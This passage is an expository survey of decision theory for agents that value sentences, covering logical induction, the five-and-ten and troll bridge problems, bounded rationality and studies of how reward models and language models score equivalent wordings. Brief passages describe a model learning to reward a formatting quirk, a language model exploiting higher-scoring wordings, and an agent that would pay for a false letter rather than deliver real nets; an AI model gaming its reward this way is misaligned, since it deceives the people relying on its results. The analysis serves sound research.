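Demski objects to this starting point. If someone cares about beauty and the universe consists of quarks, the utility function has to detect beauty in an arrangement of quarks. But people valued beautiful things long before anyone had heard of quarks. Demski would rather start with whatever the agent can think about, which may include both tables and quarks. As in Jeffrey's theory, the agent would value events directly and never have to evaluate a whole world.

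Demski's argument about computation uses a button. Utility is 10 if the agent presses it on any day and −10 if the agent never does. We can write a history as an endless string of digits, with a 1 on the day the agent presses the button and a 0 on every other day. To compute utility in Demski's sense, a program must read such a string, print the utility to within any margin we ask for, and halt.

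No program can do this. Suppose we ask for a margin of 1 and give the program the string of all zeros. If it halts, it has read only finitely many digits, say the first N. It would therefore print the same number for a string that starts with N zeros followed by a 1. But the all-zeros string is worth −10 and the other string is worth 10, so the number can't be within 1 of both.

An agent can still have sensible expectations about the button. In Demski's example, it starts with a probability of 1/2 that it will never press the button, 1/4 that it will press it on day 1, 1/8 on day 2, and so on. After n days without a press, the probability that it will ever press the button is 1/(2ⁿ + 1), which gives these values:

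| Days without a press | Probability of ever pressing | Expected utility |
|--|--|--|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.33 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.78 |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | −9.98 |

The values obey the averaging rule. At the start, "I press on day 1" has probability 1/4 and desirability 10, and "I don't press on day 1" has probability 3/4 and desirability −3.33, so the weighted average is 0. Every number is easy to calculate, although no program can compute the utility of every complete history. The choice is also easy, and the agent presses the button at once because pressing it now is worth 10.

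Demski later explained that the post mixes three points. The first is that we can define beliefs on events without needing worlds, and the second is that we can do the same for utility. The third is that if utility is an expectation about events, it is less strange for the function on worlds that would justify it to be uncomputable. One could accept the first two points and still think that every reasonable utility function is computable.

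Bolker's axioms don't specify how an agent with limited time should keep its values coherent. In the version Demski prefers, the agent treats utility as a logically uncertain variable and has no utility function. It may update its expectation of that variable in any way that traders can't easily exploit. In the button example, the variable is 1 if the agent presses the button on some day and 0 otherwise. We can rescale it to run from −10 to 10.

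This doesn't guarantee that the agent will press the button. Suppose waiting has some benefit and the agent in fact waits forever, but the theory can't prove that it will. Two of Garrabrant and colleagues' theorems then imply that the price of "I press the button within f(n) days" goes to zero for any computable function f, however fast it grows. But the price of "I press the button on some day" settles above zero, because the theory can't refute that sentence. The agent can therefore remain fairly confident that it will press the button eventually without expecting to do so by any date it can calculate. Demski accepts that such an agent is coherent, but adds that people who built such a system might strongly object to its behaviour. He leaves open how they could give it feedback that would prevent the mistake.

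### One quantity, many sentences

We can now say what a sentence is worth to an agent that is still working out the logic. In Jeffrey's theory, as Vanessa Kosoy puts it in a review of Demski's post, desirability corresponds to expected utility given that a proposition is true. If U is the uncertain quantity the agent cares about, the natural definition of a sentence's desirability on day n is therefore

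desₙ(φ) = Eₙ(U given φ).

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the agent cares only about whether some sentence G is true, so that U is 1 if G is true and 0 if not. Apart from a vanishing error, the definition then becomes

desₙ(φ) = Pₙ(G ∧ φ) / Pₙ(φ).

Suppose p and q are provably equivalent and the theory can't refute them. On a given day, the agent may value them very differently, because its prices for p and q, or for "G and p" and "G and q", may not match yet. But all these prices converge, and their limits obey the ordinary laws of probability, so p and q have the same limit, as do "G and p" and "G and q". Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that the price of a sentence the theory can't refute never tends to zero, so neither value involves dividing by a price that tends to zero. The values of p and q therefore converge to the same number.

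In the limit, this is Jeffrey's theory again. The averaging rule holds, every tautology has the same value, and desirability attaches to the classes of logically equivalent sentences that make up the Lindenbaum–Tarski algebra. The class of contradictions is the only one with probability zero. Differences in value that come from not having worked out the logic occur only before the limit, and estimates that are still changing can account for them without a new kind of value.

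An agent that knows p and q are equivalent but still values them differently doesn't fit this account. Once "p if and only if q" is on the list, "G and p" and "G and q" are worth the same in every plausible world. A trader can then buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one without risk, as with φ and ¬¬φ. The trade works even if nobody ever finds out whether G is true, because the shares cancel either way.

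Logical induction does not refute caring about wording, though. The market's prices represent the agent's beliefs. Jeffrey and Demski's assumption that a sentence's value is the expectation of a single quantity already excludes this kind of caring. An agent that cares about wording could have good prices for every sentence and still use one quantity to value p and another to value q. With a single quantity, it could care only about facts such as which words a contract contains, and the equivalence condition already allows that.

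Nobody can look up how good the world is, which raises the question of where the price of U comes from. In the discussion below his post, Demski suggested that shares in utility could pay out gradually as the agent receives rewards. If they never paid anything, he said, they would still settle at some price, like collector's items, and traders would still make the agent's conditional values more coherent. Trading would then keep the agent's values consistent without making them correct in any further sense.

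### Sentences that become very improbable

So far p and q have been a fixed pair. The position is worse for a sequence of pairs whose probabilities tend to zero, because desirability divides one price by another. Suppose the agent has matching prices for p and q but is still off by $0.01 on "G and q":

| Price of p and of q | Price of "G and p" | Price of "G and q" | des(p) | des(q) |
|--|--|--|--|--|
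| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The same small error hardly matters in the first row but doubles the value of q in the second. Dividing by a small probability caused the same problem earlier with two descriptions of a lottery win.

The theorem about sequences guarantees that gaps between prices shrink, but not that they shrink faster than the prices themselves. Suppose that on day n, pₙ and qₙ each have a price of 2^(−n), "G and pₙ" has a price of 0.9 × 2^(−n), and "G and qₙ" has a price of 0.1 × 2^(−n). The gaps all shrink to zero, but the desirabilities of pₙ and qₙ stay at 0.9 and 0.1. Garrabrant and colleagues warn that when the probability of a condition goes to zero, the conditional probabilities won't necessarily be reasonable.

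Whether traders can correct this depends on how soon the equivalence is proved. If it already follows from the day's list, buying "G and qₙ" and selling "G and pₙ" is risk-free, so a trader can do it 2ⁿ times on day n. With a gap of 0.8 × 2^(−n), the trader makes $0.80 every day, so the market isn't a logical inductor. But if the proof is still far off, the trader could lose almost $1 on each pair in some plausible world. A trader that can afford only one open pair at a time would make at most $0.80 from the entire sequence. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the agent thinks two sentences are very unlikely and hasn't yet recognised that they're equivalent. Such sentences could describe options the agent is almost sure it won't choose, which matters when it uses these values to choose an action.

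Sentences that the theory refutes are a different case, because nothing in the theorems makes their values converge and there is no reason to want them to. Suppose the agent has taken the earlier box, which is empty if a remote digit is 1 and holds $200 otherwise. Before computing the digit, the agent sensibly values "the digit is 1" at $0 and "the digit is 2" at $200. If the digit is really 4, the theory refutes both sentences, so they are provably equivalent to each other and to "1 = 2". Their prices go to zero, and the agent no longer needs to value either one.

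The formula itself won't remove them, however. When the price of φ is exactly zero, Garrabrant and colleagues set every probability given φ to 1 because this simplifies their proofs. If we used this convention to define desirability, every sentence with a price of zero would get the highest possible value. On any given day, their algorithm assigns a price of zero to all but finitely many sentences, so true sentences it hasn't reached yet also have a price of zero. An agent that valued sentences this way would have to leave the zero-priced ones unranked, as Bolker does with the contradiction, and would probably do well to ignore those with very low prices too.

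### Kosoy's objections

Kosoy, who also works on the theory of rational agents, agrees with Demski that an agent shouldn't have to define its preferences in terms of fundamental physics. But in her review of the post, she argues that Jeffrey's framework offers at best a hint of a solution. A complete solution would specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions, explain how observations change the desirabilities of those propositions, and prove that the resulting theory gives useful guidance. Kosoy believes Demski expects logical induction to provide all this, but thinks he hasn't shown that it can.

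Logical induction provides some of what Kosoy asks for. It works with any formal language that contains enough logic. It also covers observations to some extent, because Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning a logical inductor on a growing list of new sentences produces a logical inductor for the enlarged theory. Kosoy's demand for guidance is harder to meet, because the theorems concern long-run behavior and don't show that an agent using the inductor's expectations will choose well.

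Her second objection is that we can solve the problem about physics without giving up utility functions. She points to infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory in which the agent considers a set of probability distributions instead of just one, and judges a plan by its worst expected result. Kosoy acknowledges that this theory has drawbacks, chiefly the monotonicity principle, which roughly means that the agent can't regard running extra computations as bad. In the discussion she explains the general idea more simply, saying that the agent has a utility function over the large-scale things it cares about and learns later how those things behave in finer detail.

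Demski replied that people may not have one fixed set of large-scale concepts. Someone might see the world partly as a classical economist and partly as a hippie, and combining the values in these two views could take endless philosophical work. He compared this to a logical inductor, which gets ever closer to a coherent probability function without reaching one. Kosoy saw no reason to expect a mathematical theory of rationality to settle such conflicts. She would describe people as having preferences that change over time, and let an AI system learn how they change.

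Kosoy is also unconvinced by the button. She doubts that we need uncomputable utility functions, and she gives a counterexample in which valuing events directly doesn't avoid the difficulty. Suppose somebody picks a program at random by tossing coins, and the button goes down on day n if the program halts after n steps. This process is easy to simulate for any number of days, but the probability that the button ever goes down is the probability that a random program halts. This is Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute to any desired accuracy.

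Waiting doesn't help. Write Ω for Chaitin's constant and Ωₙ for the probability that the program halts within n steps, which we can calculate. If the button hasn't gone down by day n, the probability that it ever will is

(Ω − Ωₙ) / (1 − Ωₙ),

and anyone who could compute this could also compute Ω. Demski's agent had an easy calculation only because he gave it convenient probabilities.

A logical inductor will still give the agent a number to use, but it will be too high. If a program halts, the probability assigned to "this program halts" eventually goes to 1. If a program runs forever and the theory can't prove it, the probability settles above zero. The average of these limits over all programs is therefore above Ω. The agent overestimates the chance that the button will ever go down, and further thinking won't correct this.

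Replying to another reader, Demski pointed out that the difficulty depends on countable additivity, the rule that the probability of "the button goes down on some day" must equal the sum of the probabilities for each day. He argued that Jeffrey's framework doesn't need this rule, since no agent can enforce it by checking finitely many beliefs. That is true of the averaging rule, which combines two sentences at a time, although Bolker's theorem also assumes infinite disjunctions and a continuous ranking. Logical inductors violate countable additivity. For the agent that waits forever, the probability of pressing the button on each particular day goes to zero, but the probability of pressing it on some day doesn't. Dropping countable additivity makes the agent's values computable by allowing it to hope for a press on some day while ruling out each day in turn. This seems a serious drawback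 for an agent that cares only about whether the button gets pressed.

Kosoy also noted in the discussion that there may be no best plan with utilities like these. If each day's delay brings a small benefit and never pressing is a disaster, then pressing on day 100 is better than pressing on day 99, day 101 is better still, and so on. Demski answered that the agent should aim to keep its losses within some bound instead of looking for the best plan, and admitted that this is harder for utility than for belief. A logical inductor can learn from its mistakes about a slow program once the program finishes, but an agent that keeps putting off pressing the button never reaches a day when it finds out it has waited too long.

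## From valued sentences to a chosen action

Suppose an agent has a value for every sentence. The obvious way to act on these values is to list the sentences that describe its options, such as "I take the box" and "I take the $100", and make the most valuable one true. But these sentences leave open much of what would happen. To compare them, the agent also has to evaluate actions it won't take, and at some point it has to stop thinking and choose.

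### Making a sentence true

The sentence "The minimum wage is $15" doesn't settle whether businesses close or employers replace workers with machines. In *Language-based Decisions*, Bjorndahl and Halpern (2021) deal with such gaps by extending the theory of choice among programs. The basic action do(φ) means that the agent somehow makes φ true. Doing nothing is do(true), and the agent can combine actions with "if … then … else".

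To fill in what φ leaves open, they use a selection function c, a device that the philosopher Robert Stalnaker introduced in 1968 to interpret sentences about what would happen if something were the case. For each state s, c(s, φ) is a state where φ is true, which we can think of as the closest such state to s. Then

EU(do(φ)) = Σ P(s) × u(c(s, φ)), summing over the states s.

Suppose a policymaker thinks the economy is healthy with probability 0.7. If it is, the closest state with a $15 wage has no job losses and is worth 10. If it isn't, the closest such state has heavy job losses and is worth −20. Doing nothing is worth 0. Raising the wage is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, and raising it only if the economy is healthy is worth 7. A colleague might have the same probabilities and utilities but a different selection function, one that selects the state with heavy job losses whether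 or not the economy is healthy. For this colleague, raising the wage is worth −20.

Because the function c takes the sentence itself as input, it can select different states for two equivalent sentences unless closeness comes from an ordering. Suppose each state s has a list of all states from closest to furthest, and c(s, φ) is the first state on that list where φ is true. Equivalent sentences are true in the same states, so c selects the same state for both.

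Bjorndahl and Halpern's representation theorem uses an ordering of this kind, and one of their axioms already implies the equivalence condition for actions. The axiom says that if a sentence φ is equivalent to a disjunction φ₁ ∨ … ∨ φₙ, then in any fully described situation, doing φ must be exactly as good as doing one of the φᵢ. When n = 1, doing φ must therefore be exactly as good as doing the equivalent sentence φ₁. Bjorndahl and Halpern want to allow people to react differently to a rule that every citizen must receive $15 an hour and a rule that every employer must pay it. Their theorem allows this only if the two rules are separate basic sentences in the language, like the survival and mortality wordings in the cancer study.

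Under Jeffrey's averaging rule, a disjunction is never worth more than both its parts, but that rule doesn't carry over to these actions. Suppose a bus and a tram are equally likely to come first, boarding whichever comes first is worth 10, and waiting for the other is worth 0. Then do(I take the bus) and do(I take the tram) are each worth 5. But if the closest way to take "the bus or the tram" is to board whichever comes first, do(I take the bus or the tram) is worth 10.

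The theorem also places almost no constraint on the agent's probabilities. Its states include how things were before the action as well as how they are now, so a change in utilities can offset any change in probabilities. The proof works with any probabilities that are above zero for every complete description.

Bjorndahl and Halpern exclude contradictions from the sentences an agent can make true. This causes no problem for a policymaker setting a wage. But an agent that knows its own program might be able to prove that it won't take some action. It could then refute the sentence describing that action, but it would still need to know what the action would be worth.

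### Five dollars or ten

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants only money. If the agent knows it will take the $5, the sentence "I take the $10" has probability zero, and calculating its desirability means dividing zero by zero.

An agent that uses proofs instead of probabilities can go wrong in a more surprising way. Suppose it knows its own program and the program of its environment, which pays it the value of the bill it takes. It looks for proofs of sentences of the form

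if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y,

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. If its search ends without one, it takes the $10.

If the search is long enough, it always finds such a proof, though one would expect it to find none. Let P be the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent finds a proof with x greater than y and takes the $5.
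2. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true too, because in classical logic an "if … then" sentence is true whenever its first part is false.
4. So if P has a proof, P is true, and the agent's theory can prove this.

By Löb's theorem (1955), a theory that proves "if P has a proof, then P is true" also proves P. So P has a proof, and the agent takes the $5. Thinking for longer doesn't help, and neither does experience, because the agent expects $5 and gets $5.

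Here an agent has a good reason, unrelated to wording, to value provably equivalent sentences differently. Once its theory proves that it takes the $5, the theory refutes both "I take the $10 and get $10" and "I take the $10 and get $0". The two sentences are therefore provably equivalent, and both are the contradiction in the Lindenbaum–Tarski algebra. But to choose well, the agent has to see that the first describes what would happen if it took the $10 and the second doesn't. For that, it needs impossible states in which it takes the $10, and some reason to treat the ones where it gets $10 as the closest. Demski and Garrabrant point out that most existing accounts of counterfactual reasoning don't cover logically impossible cases like this.

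They also admit to cheating slightly, because their agent takes the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 by default. An agent could instead act on the first proof it finds about what both bills pay. Its choice would then depend on the order of its search, and in this example a proof that reads the payoffs off the environment's program is very short. A forum post, *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, raises a related objection. "The agent proves P" can mean that P is provable in the agent's theory or that the agent's particular search finds the proof, and the argument needs both meanings. This seems right, so a carefully designed agent can avoid the trap. But in a complicated environment the proof from the program may be long, and the designer would have to ensure that the agent finds it first.

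Agents that condition on logical probabilities can make a similar mistake. Suppose an agent uses a logical inductor's prices as probabilities, and "I take the $10" has a price of 0.001 while "I take the $10 and get $10" has a price of 0.0001. If the only other possibility is getting nothing, the agent expects $1 from taking the $10, so it takes the $5. Both prices can fall towards zero while their ratio stays wrong, as can happen with other sentences that become very improbable. If the agent has to estimate what taking the $10 pays, traders may be unable to correct the ratio, because shares in both sentences are worthless whenever the agent takes the $5.

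Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) say in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that maximising expected utility with the probabilities of Garrabrant and colleagues fails because of this difficulty with actions not taken, and that randomising over actions can solve it. If the agent picks a bill at random on 2 per cent of days, it takes the $10 on at least one day in a hundred, and traders who know what that bill pays can profit from the mistake. The agent keeps choosing at random on those days even after it has learned which bill is better, which costs it an average of 5 cents a day.

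### The troll bridge

Exploration can mislead an agent if an action turns out differently when the agent takes it at random. In the version of the troll bridge problem in the post *passing troll bridge*, an agent gets 1 for crossing a bridge and 0.5 for staying put. But if the agent crosses only because it is exploring, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0.

Suppose the agent explores on 2 per cent of days and crosses on half of those. If it also crosses on all the other days, 98 of every 99 crossings succeed, so it values crossing at about 0.99 and keeps crossing. If it stays put on the other days, every crossing fails, so it values crossing at 0 and keeps staying put. Each habit produces experience that supports it, so an agent that stays put may never discover that it could safely cross on purpose.

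The post *Troll Bridge* describes a version for an agent that uses proofs. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying put is worth 0, and being on the bridge when it blows up is worth −10. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent's theory, Peano arithmetic, is inconsistent. The agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing leads to 10 or to 0. Let X be the sentence "if I cross, I get −10".

1. Suppose X has a proof, and suppose the agent crosses.
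2. The agent must also have proved that crossing leads to 10 or to 0.
3. The theory then proves two different payoffs for the same crossing, so it is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.

So if X has a proof, X is true. By Löb's theorem, it follows that X has a proof. The agent never crosses, although Peano arithmetic is consistent and the bridge is safe.

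The agent seems to have treated a correct prediction about itself as a consequence of crossing, as a causal decision theorist would say, though it isn't obvious that this is a mistake. Somebody who knew the agent's program and saw it crossing would be right to conclude that its theory was inconsistent. But the agent's decision can't make arithmetic inconsistent, because the consistency of the theory affects what the agent does.

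For logical inductors, the result may depend on how quickly prices respond to proofs. *passing troll bridge* concludes that if a price jumps to 1 as soon as a proof appears, the agent probably refuses to cross. If limits on what traders can bet make prices respond more slowly, the agent might not believe X as soon as it has a proof, and the argument from Löb's theorem can fail.

The later post *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* rejects the search for a single correct way to evaluate actions the agent won't take. It treats such evaluations as subjective, like probabilities, and looks for a few coherence conditions they should satisfy. The agent may then prove X and still expect crossing to go well, so "the agent doesn't cross" no longer follows from "the agent proves X". This allows the agent to cross or, without further conditions, to refuse.

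### When to stop computing

Even an agent that can evaluate all its options has to decide how long to think about them. The standard rule comes from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*. A computation is worth the expected value of the action the agent would choose afterwards, minus the expected value of the action it would choose now, minus the value lost by taking the time to compute.

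An agent that cares only about expected winnings can take either $100 or a box that is empty if a remote digit is 1 and otherwise holds $200. If it doesn't compute the digit, it takes the box, which is worth 0.9 × $200 = $180 on average. If it computes the digit first, it takes the $100 when the digit is 1 and the box otherwise, for an average of 0.1 × $100 + 0.9 × $200 = $190. It should therefore compute the digit if doing so costs less than $10.

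In the 1991 version of the example, Lipman suggests a box that is empty if a certain 500-digit number is prime. Only about one in 1,150 numbers of that length is prime, so checking is worth about 9 cents. The difference between $10 and 9 cents comes entirely from how likely the result is to change the agent's choice.

An agent that applies the rule one step at a time can miss a worthwhile computation. Suppose computing the remote digit directly costs $12, but a $1 program shows whether it is odd, and if it is, a second program can find the digit for $6. The box holds $200 if the digit is even and is still worth four fifths of that, or $160, if it is odd, so the agent takes it either way. The first program can't change the choice by itself, so an agent that looks only one step ahead won't run it. But running the first program, and then the second if the digit is odd, costs an average of 1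 + 0.5 × 6 = $4 and brings the full gain of $10.

To avoid this mistake, the agent has to compare whole plans for computing, which also takes computation. It may also not know how long a program will run, which brings back the regress of thinking about how much to think. For that reason, MacFie leaves uncertainty about running time out of the model of fair bets, and describes a complete decision theory that accounts for the resources computation uses as a larger goal.

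Lipman's model stops the regress by counting every way of thinking further as an option. It starts with a set of actions, D₀, and the agent's uncertainty about them, S₀. The next set, D₁, adds every procedure that computes something about S₀ and then acts. The agent may be unsure what resources these procedures require, or whether its calculator can run them. This additional uncertainty is S₁. Procedures for investigating S₁ give D₂, and so on.

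The finite levels together don't contain every procedure. A procedure could compute something about S₀, then S₁, then S₂, and so on without end, and no finite level would contain it. Lipman therefore adds further levels after all the finite ones, and proves that the process eventually reaches a set of options that another level wouldn't enlarge. The finite levels are enough if the number of steps is limited and each computation has finitely many possible results and draws on a limited number of levels. These conditions seem reasonable for a real machine.

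The theorem takes as given how good each option seems to the agent before it has computed anything. For a machine, somebody has to supply these initial evaluations. Lipman also notes that no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself.

Russell and colleagues later proposed bounded optimality as a way around the regress. The designer looks for the program that performs best among those the machine can run, and the program itself doesn't have to work out whether it is stopping at the right time. Oesterheld and colleagues object that such programs are generally hard to find, and that the designer may run into the same paradoxes as the agent.

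### Learning which recommendations pay

Oesterheld and colleagues instead ask how an agent should learn from a long series of decisions. In each round, the agent faces a finite set of options, described in some language. It chooses one and estimates its reward, a number between 0 and 1, before receiving it. The theory doesn't define what reward the other options would have given.

A hypothesis in this theory is a program that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward. The agent tests a hypothesis by taking the option it recommends. The hypothesis's record is the total, over all its tests, of the reward received minus the reward promised. A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two conditions:

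- In the long run, its estimates are no higher on average than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must test it infinitely often, and its record in the rounds where the agent rejects it must fall without limit.

The second condition usually covers every efficiently computable hypothesis, meaning every program that runs within a time limit that may grow from round to round.

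Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the conditions with bets on binary digits of π, but a series of boxes works too. Let each box depend on a different remote digit that the agent can't predict, and count $200 as a reward of 1, so that the $100 is worth 0.5. One hypothesis always recommends the box and promises 0.89. The boxes pay 0.9 on average, so the hypothesis's record rises by about 0.01 per test. The agent can therefore reject it only finitely often, and from some round on the agent's estimate must be at least 0.89. Since the agent can't keep overestimating, it must earn at least 0.89 on average, which means taking the box at least 97.5 per cent of the time. Hypotheses that promise amounts closer to 0.9 push this share towards 100 per cent. A hypothesis that promises 0.95 falls short by about 0.05 per test, so after 1,000 tests its record is about −50 and the agent has good reason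 to reject it.

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. In each round, every hypothesis bids the reward it predicts, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and collects the reward. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so even one with a bad record eventually gets another chance.

This can take a very long time. In the paper's example of a suitable schedule, hypothesis number i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. If the thousandth hypothesis needs a wealth of 0.5 to win its first auction, it has to wait about 10^217,000 rounds. A more generous schedule would shorten the wait, but the agent could overestimate its rewards by more in the meantime.

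The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it covers. If they had the same time limit, one of the hypotheses could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option every time and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would never test it.

The main guarantees concern average rewards:

- If the agent can efficiently identify an option that pays at least a certain amount in each round, its average reward is eventually at least the average of those amounts.
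- If an option's payoffs look random to anyone with the agent's computing resources, the agent eventually earns at least their expected value on average.
- In a game between two such agents, each eventually gets at least the most it could secure against any opponent. They can also learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, though the theory doesn't guarantee that they will.

The first guarantee limits what a trader can gain by repeatedly redescribing a contract. If refusing to trade leaves the agent with a known amount each round, its average loss per round must shrink to zero. Its total losses can still grow without limit, as long as they grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

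### What the agent avoids and what it gives up

The guarantee about known payoffs also solves the five-and-ten problem when the agent faces it repeatedly. A hypothesis that recommends taking the $10 and predicts a $10 payoff is right in every test, so the agent can't keep rejecting it and ends up taking the $10 in nearly every round. A proof that the $10 pays nothing can't prevent this, because the agent learns only from the payoffs it receives. The troll bridge is harder because, if the troll counts a test as a bad reason to cross, any hypothesis that recommends crossing fails its tests, and the agent learns to stay put.

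Since the theory doesn't define rewards for options the agent didn't take, it also avoids a contradiction that affects logically omniscient agents. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. Whichever option an omniscient agent foresees itself taking, it would prefer the other. The inductive agent finds that it gets 0 whenever it takes the second option, so it settles on the first.

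A more common standard in learning theory is to minimise regret, the difference between the reward the agent received and the reward the best option would have given. Oesterheld and colleagues give an example where minimising regret lowers the agent's reward. Let p be the probability that the agent takes the first of two options. The first gives a reward of 1/4 + p/2, and the second gives p/4 more. An agent certain to take the first gets 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25, because the second would have given 1. An agent certain to take the second has no regret but gets only 0.25.

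These results concern an agent that estimates only the reward it is about to receive, not a value for every sentence, and that ignores how its choice affects later rounds. The conditions require it to treat equivalent descriptions of an option alike only so far as this affects its rewards. Oesterheld and colleagues ask whether a stronger criterion could also give the agent the kind of coherence that logical inductors have, and conjecture that logical inductors with randomisation could be used to build agents like theirs.

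The agent also can't pursue anything that never affects its rewards. Suppose it can either send mosquito nets to a distant village or pay somebody to write a convincing letter saying the nets have arrived. In Jeffrey's theory, "the village has nets" can be more desirable than "the village has no nets, but I get a letter saying it does", even if the agent will never find out which is true. If both options lead to the same letter, and the reward depends only on the letter, the inductive agent has no reason to prefer sending the nets. If the reward were instead based on a logical inductor's estimate of whether the village has nets, the agent would learn to do whatever raised the estimate, and the letter might raise it just as much as the nets.

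## How language models and reward models treat equivalent wordings

Language models and reward models are real systems that take strings as input. Given descriptions of two outcomes, a language model outputs which one it prefers. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, which developers use to train language models or to pick their best answers. Neither system first merges equivalent sentences, as the Lindenbaum–Tarski construction does. If two equivalent wordings get the same value, this must result from training, and we can measure how often it happens.

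Researchers change wordings in several ways, and how a model should respond depends on the change. Logically equivalent sentences, such as a sentence and its double negation, should get the same value. A good paraphrase should too, but someone has to judge whether it means the same thing. Negating a yes-or-no question should reverse the answer. Reordering multiple-choice options should change which letter the model picks, but not which option.

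### Scores for reworded answers

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested ten leading reward models on pairs of responses, one better and one worse. They changed the text in 28 ways. Some changes preserve the meaning by design, such as renaming the variables in a program. Others, such as typos and machine-written paraphrases, usually preserve it. Wu and colleagues mainly checked whether the better response still scored higher, since a change like adding quotation marks might reasonably lower both scores.

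All the models became less accurate, and some did worse than chance. In the mathematics problems, the correct answer had always appeared in a box and the wrong one under a heading. Swapping these formats cut one model's accuracy from over 95 per cent to 73 per cent, apparently because it had learned to reward the box. A language model trained on such scores can learn to use the wordings that score higher, much as a trader would look for profitable redescriptions.

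As a remedy, Wu and colleagues add a penalty to the training of the reward model. For each prompt x and response y with a known score s, another model writes a paraphrase y′ of the response. Training then minimises the average of

(RM(x, y) − s)² + α × (RM(x, y) − RM(x, y′))².

The first term keeps scores close to the known ones, and the second penalises different scores for a response and its paraphrase. The number α, usually 10, sets the weight of the penalty. This table gives the percentage of pairs that each reward model ranked correctly:

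| Type of prompt | Standard training, original text | Standard training, changed text | With penalty, original text | With penalty, changed text |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Harder chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

On chat prompts, the penalty roughly halves the drop in accuracy caused by rewording, but it also lowers accuracy somewhat on the original text. On safety prompts, it lowers accuracy on both the original and the reworded text. When reward models with and without the penalty selected responses or examples for further training, a judge model preferred the penalised model's results in up to 59 per cent of cases.

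Surprisingly, little of the improvement is on paraphrased prompts. On reasoning prompts, the drop from paraphrasing alone grew slightly, from 4.9 points to 5.5, while the average drop from other changes fell from 21.9 to 16.6. The penalty may make the model generally less sensitive to surface details without teaching it which sentences are equivalent. The penalty could also do harm if the machine-written paraphrases are inaccurate. For example, if a paraphrase changes "at least 18" to "over 18", the penalty trains the model to ignore a real difference.

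### Utilities fitted to descriptions

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a kayak". They asked each question several times, with the options in both orders, and fitted a utility with mean μ and variance σ² to each outcome. The probability of choosing x over y is then

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

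where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model chooses x about 84 per cent of the time. These utilities fitted larger models better, and fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples from the largest models formed a cycle.

One of their tests comes close to testing Jeffrey's averaging rule. They compared the utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" with the probability-weighted average of the utilities of individual Democratic candidates winning. In Jeffrey's theory the two must match if the list of candidates is complete. The difference was smaller in more capable models.

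Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether wording affected the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, rephrased the question, and relabelled the options. The utilities remained highly correlated. But a correlation can stay high even if a few outcomes change value a lot, and it stays the same if all values shift equally. The checks also changed the wording for every outcome at once, so the models never had to choose between two descriptions of the same outcome. The checks are therefore good evidence that the overall ranking is stable, but weaker evidence that any particular pair of equivalent sentences has the same value.

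The order of the options mattered in some close choices. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever option was labeled A. It consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always picking A is the model's way of expressing indifference, and averaging over both orders makes the utilities fit better. But the model's values may instead be too vague to rank the two options. An indifferent model should switch to the money if the offer rises slightly, whereas one with vague values might keep picking A over a wide range of amounts. The reported amounts are too far apart to show which explanation is right.

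*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared how 20 models choose between gambles. Order strongly affected the choices of conversational models but hardly affected those of reasoning models, and comparisons of related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning explains much of the difference. The paper's test of gains and losses is less relevant here because it counts a model as consistent if it makes opposite choices in the two versions, whereas equivalent descriptions should lead to the same choice.

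*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) reports that replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" could also substantially change a model's moral judgements. Oh and Demberg argue that earlier conclusions about such judgements are therefore unreliable. Mazeika and colleagues may have found more stability partly because they averaged over both orders of the options, which cancels a simple preference for one label.

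Later work supports the fitted utilities in some respects but raises doubts about what they represent. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, and the utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of choices left out of the fitting, but it also reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's deployment context changes its preferences between countries. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) asked models different types of question about flights, apartments and hotel rooms, tested whether a single utility in dollars could account for all the answers, and concluded that the judgements are inconsistent. A model can therefore answer one type of question very consistently without one set of values behind all its answers.

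### Negated questions and forecasts

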